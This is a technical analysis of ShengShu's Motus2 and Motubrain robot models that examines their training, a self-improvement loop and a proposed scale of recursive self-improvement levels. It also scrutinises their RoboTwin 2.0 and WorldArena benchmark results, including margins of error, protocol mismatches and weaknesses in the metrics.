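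with $\beta = 0.1$. Expanding the squares shows that, for a single candidate, this is smallest when

$$u - u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{2w-1}{\beta}\,\big(u^{*} - u_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Training moves the policy towards a candidate with a weight of 1 and away from one with a weight of 0. A weight of 0.5 leaves the policy unchanged. In the example, the network becomes more likely to suggest a new grip and less likely to keep turning.

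The program weights candidates only relative to one another, so if all eight are bad, the least bad one still gets a high weight. To counter this, the program adds the recorded action to each group and always gives it a weight of 1.

This stage changes only the weights responsible for actions. The evaluator and the world model stay fixed, which keeps the standard constant during training but leaves their mistakes uncorrected. If the world model wrongly predicts that a forced turn will seat the bulb, the policy learns to force it. The robot carries out none of the eight candidates, so no real result can contradict the prediction. ShengShu calls Motus2 "self-evolving", but 具身研习社 points out that the loop runs within post-training for particular tasks and isn't unlimited learning in the open world.

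### Training data from human hands

Motus2 controls robot hands with 20 or 22 joints each, whereas Motubrain's April format had a single number for the gripper. Steering such hands remotely is slow, so Bi and colleagues relied mainly on first-person recordings of people, about 130,000 hours before filtering. One open-source collection, Egocentric-100K, supplied 100,500 of these hours, at a resolution of only 480 by 360 pixels.

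Training starts from Alibaba's Wan 2.2, as it did for Motus, and not from Vidu. The network first learns to predict video from single-camera recordings. It then learns video and hand movements together from stereo recordings, whose two views provide information about depth. To turn a human movement into a robot movement, software tracks 21 points on each hand and calculates the 20 joint angles that would put a robot hand in the most similar position.

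The next stage uses just over 100 hours of data to adapt the network to robots. The data includes robot trajectories and tens of hours of people working in sensor gloves with no robot present.

Bi and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 to 20,000 hours of stereo recordings and measured how well the models predicted human hand movements. The error fell steadily from roughly 0.063 to 0.051, or by about 0.0035 for each doubling of the data. They didn't test whether robots became more successful at the same rate. The stereo collections listed in the paper add up to only 17,400 hours, which leaves the 20,000-hour figure unexplained.

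### Correcting a movement by touch

When a robot closes its fingers around a paper cup, its hand hides the contact from the cameras, so they can't show whether the fingers are holding the cup, crushing it or just missing it. Motus2 adds a small network, the *tactile expert*, that uses touch sensors in the hand to correct the movement.

Running the whole model for every new touch reading would take too long, so the two networks divide the denoising. The main network denoises a chunk until the noise level is 0.2 and stores its intermediate results. The program splits the 1.6-second chunk into eight parts of 0.2 seconds. Just before the robot carries out each part, the tactile expert takes the latest readings and removes the remaining noise. If the cup starts to slip, the robot can change its grip within a fraction of a second instead of waiting for the next chunk. The main network has mostly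 settled the large movement by then, so the tactile expert can make only small corrections.

During training, the tactile expert also predicts the forces that will follow each part of the movement, which should teach it how actions affect contact. With the expert, the robot pulled a paper cup from a stack in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 without it. The robot tore a paper towel from a roll in 14 of 20 attempts with the expert, compared with 11 without it.

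Touch data are harder to scale up than video. A sensor glove produces false signals when its fabric bends. A glove made for a person also doesn't fit a robot hand, so Bi and colleagues can't transfer touch recordings directly from people to robots.

### What the 75 per cent refers to

The main experiment had five tasks on a real robot, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. Every model received the same further training on the target tasks.

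| Model before training on the tasks | Place ball | Multi-finger grasp | Attach eraser | Screw in bulb | Put phone in box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After human recordings | 60% | 35% | 90% | 55% | 15% | 51% |
| After human and robot recordings | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 84% |

The last two rows are the most convincing result in the paper. Adding just over 100 hours of robot-related data to what the network had learned from people raised the average by 33 percentage points. The zeros are less informative. Wan 2.2 had never been trained to produce actions, and Physical Intelligence developed π0.5 mainly for robots with grippers, so neither was likely to learn to control a many-jointed hand from the task data alone.

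None of these figures involves the scoring loop. Bi and colleagues tested the loop on the two tasks with the lowest success rates, switching planning (choosing the best of several chunks) and reinforcement learning on and off separately.

| Version | Put phone in box | Multi-finger grasp | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motus2 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 65% |
| With planning | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 67.5% |
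| With reinforcement learning | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 72.5% |
| With both | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 75% |

The 75 per cent in the headline of DeepTech深科技's *机器人开始学会“三思而后行”？* (2026) matches the last row. It is the average for two tasks with the full loop, which is why it is lower than the 84 per cent average for all five tasks without the loop.

The whole loop added four successes in 40 attempts, and planning added only one in either comparison. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the loop's gain of 10 percentage points would be about 20 points either way. The figures are consistent with a modest benefit but don't establish one. Planning also takes extra computation because the network has to generate a video for every candidate. The paper doesn't report how many candidates the robot compared or how long this took.

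Another experiment tested memory. In one task, someone hides a block under a cup and shuffles the cups, so the current image doesn't show where the block is. A version of Motus2 that kept all earlier images succeeded in 57.5 per cent of attempts at this task and a button-pressing task, compared with 25 per cent for a version that compressed older images to save computation.

### Motubrain-Harness

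In ShengShu's Motubrain-Harness, a separate language model helps plan the task while Motubrain 2.0 produces the movements, according to Leiphone. A *harness* is everything around a trained model that affects how it works, such as its instructions, its memory of earlier attempts and the code that connects it to tools. In the flower task, the language model could split the job into placing each stem and then spraying. If the robot sprayed too early, the system could add an instruction to check the vase before spraying.

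*JustRUA* (2026), a study of OpenAI's GPT-6 as a robot controller, describes a similar loop in more detail. A coding agent wrote a small Python library of operations, at first only for grasping, carrying, placing and pushing. After each round of attempts on RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, the agent reviewed the scores, action logs and videos, then revised the code and written guidance. When the robot let go of a plug before it was in place, the agent added an option to stop and check before opening the gripper. It also wrote a new operation for pushing an object into a hole.

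Leiphone calls the improvement in Motubrain-Harness "harness-level", which implies that the system revises instructions and leaves the weights of Motubrain 2.0 unchanged. ShengShu's team can read and undo a revised instruction far more easily than a change to 20 billion weights, but a better instruction can't make the robot perform a movement that Motubrain 2.0 can't produce.

The size of the gain is harder to establish. Leiphone asks how much robot time and computation companies use to raise success rates by "ten-odd" percentage points, and refers readers to Motubrain 2.0's technical report for answers. The question is about the industry in general, so the figure isn't a result for Motubrain-Harness. The robots did more than 10,000 task runs during the public training broadcast, but these include tests of the model itself, so the total doesn't show how much robot time and computation went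 into improving the harness. When the broadcast began, 爱范儿 noted that the self-improvement results still needed verification.

### Is this recursive self-improvement?

ShengShu calls the work on Motubrain-Harness *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a narrow sense, in which a model rewrites its own weights, from a broader one, in which it improves the training process and the software around it to help produce a better successor.

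For robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, proposed a stricter definition in October. They separate the system that performs tasks from the *improvement procedure*, which decides what to change and which changes to keep. Improvement is recursive only if the procedure itself gets better at producing improvements. Their scale has six levels:

| Level | What the system changes | Where the gain appears |
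|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people driving the process | |
| L1 | How it performs tasks | On the same task |
| L2 | Also how it improves | On the same task |
| L3 | How it performs tasks | Across different tasks |
| L4 | Also how it improves | Across different tasks |
| L5 | As L4, with independent proof that each new procedure works better than the last | Across different tasks |

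Zhou and colleagues found no system in the published research that met their full definition. Many developers use the term more loosely. *D-World* (2026), for example, applies it to corrections a robot makes to its model of a scene within a single attempt. Adjustments that last only one attempt are at L0.

Motus2 reaches L1 at most. Its training procedure is fixed, and Bi and colleagues measured the gain only on two tasks for which they had already trained the model. Even L1 is doubtful, because Zhou and colleagues require changes to depend on what happened when the robot acted, in reality or in a physics simulator. The scores in Motus2 come from a learned world model's predictions, which don't count by themselves.

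Motubrain-Harness does better on this point because it learns from real attempts. But if it changes only how the robot performs tasks, it is at L1, or at L3 if the gains carry over to new tasks. Calling it recursive would require evidence that it also gets better at producing revisions.

### An experiment that changed only the text

In November, Yang and Xu (2026) tested how much a robot agent could improve through changes to its harness alone, in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*. A frozen language model controlled a simulated arm through nine simple tools. The system could change only a short text of rules and measured facts that the model read before each task. A second language model studied failed attempts and proposed a new text, which the system kept only if it led to more successes on separate validation tasks without increasing the number of unsafe attempts.

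With the original text, the arm completed 42 of 99 attempts at types of task the system had never practised. The improved texts from five runs raised this to between 60 and 84, which meets the standard for L3.

Most of the gain came from using the language model more efficiently. Yang and Xu allowed 14 requests to the model per task, and with the original text the arm often used them all before finishing. With the improved texts, the model combined a whole pick-and-place movement in one request. In an earlier test without a limit, the arm had already completed 47 of 51 tasks with the original text. But with a different language model, an improved text lowered the number of successes from 21 to 13.

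Yang and Xu then made the process recursive by letting the system rewrite the instructions for proposing improvements. The new instructions produced better texts on average, with 229 successes in 297 attempts compared with 166 for the old ones. But they compared only three runs of each version, and two of the three runs with the old instructions produced no improvement, so chance could explain the difference. The new version also caused two collisions with the table, while the old one caused none. Yang and Xu therefore don't claim L5, and describe L4 as a single step with an uncertain advantage.

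In the tests on unpractised tasks, the arm hit the table in seven attempts, all with improved texts. Each collision involved a part of the gripper 12 millimetres below the point that the tools reported. The language model never received that part's position, so it couldn't learn to keep it clear of the table. Yang and Xu conclude that the robot's motion software has to enforce the clearance, where the self-improving system can't change it.

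Testing on new tasks matters because a system can improve its score by rehearsing. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026) compares robots that explore a simulated task in advance and reset it repeatedly to players who reload a saved game. In one of Yang and Xu's comparisons, a simpler method kept every revision without validating it. After three rounds, it was still improving on its practice tasks, but its score on new tasks had halved.

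Proper validation is slow on a real robot. Each round of Yang and Xu's procedure used 24 practice attempts and 144 validation attempts. At the simulator's average of about 52 seconds per attempt, a round would take almost two and a half hours of robot time, not counting the time to put the objects back in place.

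## Results in simulation on RoboTwin 2.0

Motubrain's most detailed results come from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test in which it succeeded in 95.8 per cent of attempts in clean scenes and 96.1 per cent in randomised ones. A simulator resets the scene automatically, so developers can run thousands of attempts and compare many models on the same tasks.

### Fifty tasks for two arms

*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces 50 tasks for simulated robots with two arms. Some are simple, such as pressing a stapler or ringing a bell. In others, the robot stacks three bowls, arranges blocks by size or passes a block from one hand to the other. Programs control the robot to produce the training recordings, so researchers can generate thousands without a human operator.

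Every task has a clean version and a randomised one. In the randomised version, the simulator varies five things:

- Unrelated objects clutter the table, though never ones that closely resemble the objects the task needs.
- The table surface and background change, using a library of 11,000 textures.
- The lights differ in colour, type, brightness and position.
- The height of the table varies by up to 3 centimetres.
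- The instruction uses wording that the model has not seen in training.

The model gets 100 attempts at each task in each version. A full test therefore has 10,000 attempts, half of them in clean scenes.

The benchmark was hard in its original form. Chen and colleagues trained each model on one task at a time, with 50 recordings from clean scenes. Physical Intelligence's π0 succeeded in 46.4 per cent of attempts in clean scenes and 16.3 per cent in randomised ones. DP3, a smaller model that received exact 3D data from the simulator, fell from 55.2 to 5.0 per cent.

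Chen and colleagues also tested whether RoboTwin's recordings help a real robot. A model trained on only ten real recordings succeeded in 9.0 per cent of attempts on a cluttered table with an unfamiliar background. Adding 1,000 randomised recordings from the simulator raised this to 42.0 per cent. The simulation is realistic enough to be useful for training, but a high score in it doesn't guarantee a similar score with a real robot.

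### Training on randomised scenes

The Motubrain Team used far more training data than the original test allows. According to the technical report, *Motubrain*, the team trained one model on all 50 tasks, with 50 recordings per task from clean scenes (2,500 in total) and 500 per task from randomised scenes (25,000 in total). The Tsinghua group had used the same mixture for Motus.

This changes what the randomised score measures. In the original test, a model trained only in tidy scenes has to handle clutter and strange lighting. Motubrain was trained on each task in 500 randomised scenes, so the test scenes are new combinations of the kinds of variation in its training data. Its score of 96.1 per cent therefore shows that it handles those kinds of variation well, but not how it would handle others.

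Other models' results show how much this matters. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Action Is Worth One Patch*, presented a rival world action model called PatchWAM and collected scores under both training protocols. The table combines their figures with those from the Motubrain report:

| Model | Mixed training, clean test | Mixed training, randomised test | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, randomised test |
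|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchWAM | 96.0 | 96.2 | 91.6 | 66.7 |
| Fast-WAM | 91.9 | 91.8 | 77.8 | 1.9 |
| X-WAM | 89.8 | 90.7 | 70.0 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 82.7 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 46.0 |

After mixed training, Fast-WAM beats π0.5 by 15 points in randomised scenes. After clean training, Fast-WAM fails almost every time in these scenes, while π0.5 succeeds in nearly half its attempts. The best randomised score after clean training was 67.9 per cent, by GigaBrain-0.7, a VLA. PatchWAM came close, partly because its developers altered the colours and textures of the clean training images. The Motubrain Team published no result for clean training, so nobody outside ShengShu knows how its model would compare.

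According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, a guide to the company's robot software, the official leaderboard requires models to be trained on 50 clean recordings per task and tested with 100 attempts per task, with separate scores for clean and randomised scenes. The Motubrain Team describes its model as the only one "on the leaderboard" to average more than 95 per cent in randomised scenes, but the model's training doesn't meet those rules. The team's ranking makes sense only as a comparison of published scores for mixed training.

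### Motubrain against its rivals

These are the main results from the Motubrain report, all for mixed training:

| Model | Type | Clean | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motubrain | World action model | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| LingBot-VA | World action model | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Fast-WAM | World action model | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Being-H0.7 | World action model | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Motus | World action model | 88.7 | 87.0 |
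| starVLA | VLA | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| LingBot-VLA | VLA | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 72.9 | 72.8 |

ShengShu's headline figure of 96.0 is the average of Motubrain's two scores, rounded up slightly from 95.94.

The Motubrain Team doesn't state how many attempts it ran, but every score for a single task is a whole percentage, which fits the standard 100. If $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$, the standard error of the average over 50 tasks is

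$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{50}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{50}\frac{p_i\,(1-p_i)}{100}}.$$

Motubrain's clean score has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about half a point either way. For the difference between two models of similar strength, the margin is about 0.7 points. Motubrain's leads of 2.9 and 4.6 points over LingBot-VA are much too large to be due to luck in the test attempts. The difference between its own clean and randomised scores is only 0.3 points and could easily be chance.

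The calculation accounts only for chance in the test attempts, not in training. Training again with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model, and the team reports only one score for each version.

### Tasks it always completes and tasks it doesn't

Motubrain succeeded in all 100 attempts at each of 24 tasks in clean scenes and 25 in randomised scenes. It had perfect scores in both settings for 19 tasks, including stacking three blocks, arranging blocks by size and opening a microwave. A model with a true success rate of 97 per cent would still succeed in all 100 attempts about once in 20 tests, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the model never fails.

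Some of these tasks are also easy to complete by accident. Wang and colleagues tested an untrained network with a separate set of weights for actions, which made essentially random movements. It completed 8.7 per cent of attempts, and nearly all its successes came on nine tasks where one touch or a short motion is enough, such as clicking an alarm clock or shaking a bottle. On those nine tasks, it succeeded about 43 per cent of the time. Seven of them are among the 19 tasks on which Motubrain has a perfect score.

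Motubrain's weakest task by far is hanging a mug on a rack, with a success rate of 55 per cent in clean scenes and 43 per cent in randomised ones. One arm picks up the mug and puts it down in the middle of the table. The other arm then picks it up and has to guide the handle onto the rack. This task accounted for 102 of Motubrain's 406 failures in the whole test.

Several other models do as well or better at it:

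| Model | Clean | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ZimaBlue | 67 | 80 |
| Fast-WAM | 58 | 62 |
| Motubrain | 55 | 43 |
| ARPS | 55 | 48 |
| LingBot-VA | 40 | 28 |
| Motus | 38 | 38 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 17 |

*ZimaBlue* (2026) and *The Right Future for Action* (2026) present two more world action models, ZimaBlue and ARPS, and report the scores given here for them. With 100 attempts, the margin of error for a single score near 50 per cent is about 10 points either way, so Motubrain and ARPS are roughly level. ZimaBlue's lead in randomised scenes is too large to be due to chance. However, ZimaBlue does worse at opening the microwave, succeeding in only 79 and 87 per cent of attempts, while Motubrain never failed.

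Motubrain's second-weakest task is turning a switch, at 82 and 84 per cent. It still scores far higher on this task than Fast-WAM (61 and 59) and LingBot-VA (44 and 45), and about the same as Motus (84 and 78). Its next-weakest tasks are putting bottles in a bin (87 in both) and stacking three bowls (86 and 90).

The largest improvements over Motus came in tasks where an object has to end up in exactly the right place. Motus moved a can next to a pot in 34 per cent of clean attempts, while Motubrain did so in 99 per cent. For putting a computer mouse on its pad, the success rate rose from 66 to 97 per cent.

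### What the ablations show

In an *ablation*, researchers remove one part of a system and measure the effect. The Motubrain Team tested five versions:

| Version | Clean | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Present image only, no robot pretraining, no H-bridge | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Present image only, no robot pretraining | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| With earlier images, no robot pretraining | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Present image only, with robot pretraining | 91.9 | 92.3 |
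| With earlier images and robot pretraining | 95.8 | 96.1 |

The first two rows differ only in H-bridge, the design in which video and action share attention only in the middle layers. Success was 0.5 points higher with H-bridge in clean scenes and 0.7 points higher in randomised ones. The margin of error for the average of these differences is up to 0.9 points, so H-bridge may have had no effect on success. Even that would be a good result, because H-bridge was intended partly to save computation.

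Giving the model earlier images, as in the autoregressive version, added almost 4 points with pretraining but only about 2 without it. Pretraining also helped the autoregressive version more, adding 4.3 and 4.8 points, compared with 2.3 and 2.8 for the version that receives only the present image. Together the two changes added more than 6 points, about 2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and cut the failure rate in clean scenes from 10.4 to 4.2 per cent. A model may need more varied training data before it can make good use of earlier images, but the team didn't investigate the reason.

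Without earlier images, the pretrained model scored 91.9 and 92.3 per cent, about the same as Fast-WAM. Motubrain's lead over its closest rivals therefore depends on the autoregressive version.

The difference between Motubrain and Motus is a larger effect, which the ablations don't explain. Motus scored 77.6 and 77.0 per cent without pretraining, according to thu-ml, the Tsinghua group behind it. The simplest version of Motubrain, also without pretraining, scored about 12 points higher and beat even the finished Motus. The difference could come from any of the design changes, or from longer training on the benchmark. The two teams may also mean slightly different things by "without pretraining", since neither says exactly which weights those versions started from.

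### More tasks or more data

The Motubrain Team also measured how the success rate changed with the amount of training data. In one experiment, the team trained separate models on different numbers of tasks, each until its success rate levelled off. In the other, it kept all 50 tasks but reduced the number of recordings per task, and set the number of training steps in proportion to the amount of data, with 50,000 steps for the full 27,500 recordings.

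Motubrain improved in both experiments. As the number of tasks grew, its performance rose more steeply than that of conventional VLAs. It also did better than Motus and the VLAs with less data. These results support the claim that one model can learn many tasks without the tasks interfering with each other.

The team also concludes that adding tasks helps more than adding recordings of the same tasks, because the first curve is steeper. The two experiments can't establish this. Each new task brings 550 more recordings, so going from 25 to 50 tasks also doubles the data. A fair test would keep the total number of recordings fixed and vary how many tasks they cover. The runs also had different stopping rules.

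The mixture of tasks can also affect the task curve, and the report doesn't specify which tasks count towards the average at each point. If the average covers only the training tasks, one hard task lowers it more when there are few tasks. A 50 per cent failure rate at hanging the mug would lower a ten-task average by 5 points, but a 50-task average by only 1. If the average covers all 50 tasks, a model trained on ten of them would score badly mainly because it hadn't been trained on the other 40.

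### Several scores for one rival

The score of π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0 varies enormously from one document to another:

| Source of the figure | Clean | Randomised | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motus paper | 43.0 | 43.8 | 27,500 mixed recordings, 40,000 steps |
| Scaling curves in the Motubrain report | About 68 overall | | Probably the team's own |
| Main table in the Motubrain report | 82.7 | 76.8 | Mixed recordings, steps not given |
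| Official leaderboard | 70.7 | 46.0 | 50 clean recordings per task |

The Tsinghua group's claim that Motus improved on π0.5 by more than 45 per cent comes from the lowest figures. The group means percentage points, and the claim is true only for clean scenes, where the gap was 45.7 points; in randomised scenes it was 43.2.

The group trained every model on the benchmark for 40,000 steps and called this a strict and fair test. However, Motus had already trained on RoboTwin recordings during its pretraining, while π0.5 had not. Some individual results also suggest that something went wrong with π0.5. It failed to lift a pot in all 200 attempts, while the version in the Motubrain report succeeded in 96 per cent of clean attempts and 85 per cent of randomised ones. When picking up two bottles in clean scenes, the group's version succeeded 10 per cent of the time and the Motubrain report's version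 93 per cent.

The Motubrain Team probably didn't produce the higher scores itself. Wizwand's *Bimanual Robotic Manipulation on RoboTwin Hard 2.0*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists the 76.8 beside LingBot-VA under January 2026, three months before Motubrain appeared. Two papers from June, *Light-WAM* (2026) and *AHA-WAM* (2026), give the same π0.5 score for each task as the Motubrain report. Most likely, one group trained the model and the others copied its results. This is common and saves a lot of computation, but the Motubrain report omits who trained π0.5 and for how long.

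In the scaling curves, π0.5 scores about 68 per cent, well below its scores in the main table, and the team doesn't explain the difference. The team presumably trained π0.5 itself for these curves, since nobody else had published results for those amounts of data.

The main table gives the fairest comparison because it uses the best published result for π0.5 with mixed training. Motubrain leads π0.5 by 13 points in clean scenes and 19 in randomised ones. With the same π0.5 result, Motus's lead falls from about 45 points to 6 in clean scenes and 10 in randomised ones. In a stricter comparison, one independent group would train both models on the same recordings, but that isn't possible while ShengShu keeps Motubrain's weights private.

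Other rivals also have conflicting scores. The Motubrain report gives 81.2 and 80.4 per cent for ABot-M0, another VLA, while *Riemann-1.0* (2026) gives 86.1 and 85.1. Such differences are larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models in the rankings.

### The ranking in September 2026

Motubrain held first place for mixed training until September, when Wang and colleagues published PatchWAM's results. Several other models had come close by then:

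| Model | Clean | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| PatchWAM | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Motubrain | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Riemann-1.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| ABot-M0.5 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| LingBot-VA 2.0 | 93.8 | 93.4 |

PatchWAM's average is 0.18 points higher than Motubrain's, or 18 more successes in 10,000 attempts. The margin of error for that difference is about half a point, so the two models are tied. PatchWAM was also trained on 2,100 extra recordings for seven tasks with low success rates. Riemann-1.0 had the highest average in a comparison its developers reported in August, which left out Motubrain.

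The newer models have similar scores. In September, *Learning Skills from Historical Action Trajectories* (2026) reported results for another, which succeeded in 4,659 of 5,000 clean attempts and 4,617 of 5,000 randomised ones, or 92.8 per cent overall. The benchmark still separates these models from π0.5, and it separates Motubrain and PatchWAM from most of the others. It can no longer rank the top two, and differences of half a point further down mean little.

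A tie at the top also makes it hard to credit any one design. PatchWAM has no separate action stream. It represents each action as a small image patch, which the network predicts together with one future picture instead of a whole video. When trained on the same reduced data, PatchWAM succeeded in 88.0 per cent of attempts, and a version with a separate set of weights for actions succeeded in 78.4 per cent. With 1,000 attempts each, the gap is too large to be luck in testing, but Wang and colleagues caution that the two versions also differ in how their tokens exchange information. The comparison did not include Motubrain, whose action stream starts with far more robot pretraining.

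In July, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced RoboDojo, a harder benchmark with the same lead author as RoboTwin 2.0. They criticise existing benchmarks for changing the objects, layout or wording while the robot repeats much the same movements. RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks test memory, precision, long sequences and unfamiliar instructions as well as changes of scene. In one, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot later has to pick out a matching one. RoboDojo also clutters the table with up to 25 unrelated objects, compared with at most 10 in RoboTwin 2.0. PatchWAM had the highest success rate on the RoboDojo leaderboard on 15 September 2026, at 23.6 per cent.

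## Results in video prediction on WorldArena

At the end of April 2026, Motubrain ranked first among 18 models on the public leaderboard of WorldArena, a benchmark for world models that predict video of robots at work. It scored 63.77 out of 100, and the runner-up, FlowWAM-FiveAges, scored 63.71. This score covers only the predicted videos. WorldArena also tests whether a world model is useful to a robot, but the Motubrain Team published no results for those tests.

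### What the benchmark measures

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 videos for training and 500 for testing, all from RoboTwin 2.0, the simulated test in which Motubrain also achieved its best control results. A world model receives the first image of a test video, along with an instruction or the robot's movements, and must generate the rest.

Software then rates the generated videos on 16 metrics in six groups. The last column gives Motubrain's results:

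| Group | Metric | What it measures | Motubrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Image quality | Sharpness, noise, compression faults | 0.4459 |
| | Aesthetic quality | Lighting and colour | 0.3977 |
| | JEPA similarity | Overall resemblance to the real recordings | 0.9667 |
| Motion quality | Dynamic degree | Speed of the fastest 5 per cent of pixels | 0.5148 |
| | Flow score | Average speed of all pixels | 0.4911 |
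| | Motion smoothness | How well software can guess a frame from its neighbours | 0.8566 |
| Content consistency | Subject consistency | Whether objects keep their shape | 0.8240 |
| | Background consistency | Whether the scene stays the same | 0.9021 |
| | Photometric consistency | Whether surfaces keep their texture and colour | 0.0574 |
| Physics adherence | Interaction quality | Whether contact with objects looks plausible | 0.7174 |
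| | Trajectory accuracy | Match between the arm's path and the real one | 0.4793 |
| 3D accuracy | Depth accuracy | Match between predicted and real distances | 0.8992 |
| | Perspectivity | Whether sizes, shadows and overlaps make sense | 0.9290 |
| Controllability | Instruction following | Whether the video shows the requested task | 0.8072 |
| | Semantic alignment | Match between written descriptions of the predicted and real videos | 0.8941 |
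| | Action following | Difference between videos made from different instructions | 0.0203 |

Qwen3-VL acts as the judge for interaction quality, perspectivity and instruction following. The overall score, EWMScore, is the plain average of the 16 values $s_i$, multiplied by 100. Adding Motubrain's values group by group gives

$$\frac{100}{16}\,(1.8103 + 1.8625 + 1.7835 + 1.1967 + 1.8282 + 1.7216) = \frac{100 \times 10.2028}{16} = 63.77,$$

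which matches the published score.

EWMScore does not include WorldArena's three tests of usefulness or its human ratings. In the first test, the world model generates training data for a policy, and the researchers measure how well the policy then performs. In the second, existing policies act inside the world model's predictions, and the researchers compare their success rates with those in the simulator. In the third, the world model plans the robot's movements with the help of an inverse dynamics model. For the human ratings, Shang and colleagues asked 70 people to rate 3,500 videos.

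### First place because of motion

Motubrain scored lower than FlowWAM-FiveAges in five of the six groups. Its lead comes entirely from motion quality:

| Group | Motubrain | FlowWAM-FiveAges | Effect on Motubrain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 60.34 | 62.28 | −0.36 |
| Motion quality | 62.08 | 40.84 | +3.98 |
| Content consistency | 59.45 | 67.40 | −1.49 |
| Physics adherence | 59.83 | 69.04 | −1.15 |
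| 3D accuracy | 91.41 | 96.76 | −0.67 |
| Controllability | 57.39 | 58.73 | −0.25 |
| EWMScore | 63.77 | 63.71 | +0.06 |

Without the three motion metrics, Motubrain would average 64.2 and drop to fourth, behind FlowWAM-FiveAges (69.0), GigaWorld-1 (67.7) and ABot-PhysWorld (65.9). Google's Veo 3.1, eighth on the leaderboard, would average 64.1.

Motubrain and FlowWAM-FiveAges are effectively tied. The lead is 0.06, which a difference of less than 0.01 in a single metric is enough to produce. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, but scores can change much more than this when the test changes. Alibaba's Wan 2.6 has an EWMScore of 61.86 based on the values in the original paper, but 59.80 on the later leaderboard, after the organisers released a new test set.

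All three motion metrics give higher scores for larger movements. Dynamic degree and flow score measure how far pixels move between frames, and motion smoothness adds to the score when neighbouring frames differ a lot. Shang and colleagues wanted to keep nearly still videos from scoring well, since these are easy to keep sharp and consistent. But none of the three metrics compares the amount of movement with the real recording, so a model could raise its score by exaggerating movement.

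Motubrain probably doesn't exaggerate motion much, because its trajectory accuracy of 0.48 is close to the best on the leaderboard. However, its low frame rate may have raised its flow score. The Motubrain Team generated five frames per second, and an arm moves further between frames at that rate than at 24, which raises the score unless the evaluation software corrects for it.

The comparison with commercial video generators is also less direct than it looks. *Motubrain*, the technical report, cites a lead of about four points over Wan 2.6. Motubrain had trained on RoboTwin videos and received the robot's recorded movements as input. Wan 2.6 and Veo 3.1 had to infer the movements from the task, and the benchmark's developers couldn't train them on the same data because they are closed models. These differences help explain why their trajectory accuracy is only 0.12 and 0.11, respectively.

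### Photometric consistency

To calculate photometric consistency, software estimates where each pixel moves from one frame to the next, shifts the pixels forward and then back again, and compares the result with the original frame. If $E$ is the average error, the raw score is

$$S = \frac{1}{E}\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{S_{\text{dyn}}}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $S_{\text{dyn}}$ is the dynamic degree. The second factor lowers the score of videos with less motion than a threshold $\gamma$. The benchmark then rescales the raw scores to a range from 0 to 1.

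Motubrain averages only 5.74 out of 100 for photometric consistency. In a video that does well on this metric, a green block keeps its color and texture as the gripper carries it. Shang and colleagues' example of a bad result, a video in which a block turns red on the way, scores 13.36.

This doesn't mean that objects in Motubrain's videos usually change colour. Large movements also make the pixels harder to trace, because the arm covers parts of the scene and uncovers others. Among the six models for which the Motubrain Team published every metric, photometric consistency falls almost in step with rising flow score:

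| Model | Flow score | Photometric consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 0.0826 | 0.3752 |
| GigaWorld-1 | 0.1864 | 0.2811 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.2201 | 0.3457 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 0.2922 | 0.2052 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.3357 | 0.1288 |
| Motubrain | 0.4911 | 0.0574 |

Motubrain's best and worst results may therefore partly share a cause. Blurred or flickering textures would also lower the score, and the published figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

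### Action following

A world model is useful for planning only if it makes different predictions for different movements. If it shows a flower going into a vase whatever the robot does, the robot can't use it to choose a movement.

For the action-following metric, the model generates several videos from the same first image but with different instructions. A network called CLIP turns each video into a list of numbers $f$ that describes its content, and the metric is the average difference between pairs:

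$$S_{\text{action}} = 1 - \overline{\cos(f_i, f_j)}.$$

The cosine measures how similar two videos are, and the bar marks the average over all pairs.

Motubrain scored 0.0203, which means its videos had an average similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means identical descriptions. It ranked 14th of 18 on this metric. At face value, this is a serious weakness in a model meant to predict the effects of actions.

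However, the metric is a poor test of that ability because CLIP encodes the whole scene, and a video in which the stem enters the vase has the same table, robot and background as one in which it misses. Even perfect predictions could have very similar CLIP embeddings, and the best score on the leaderboard was only 0.10.

The metric also rewards any difference, correct or not. In the original paper, the text-controlled version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had the highest action-following score (0.1418) but the second-lowest instruction-following score (0.2664). Its videos varied a lot without showing the requested tasks. In the October revision of the benchmark's second version, the developers use a more accurate name for the metric, "action response sensitivity".

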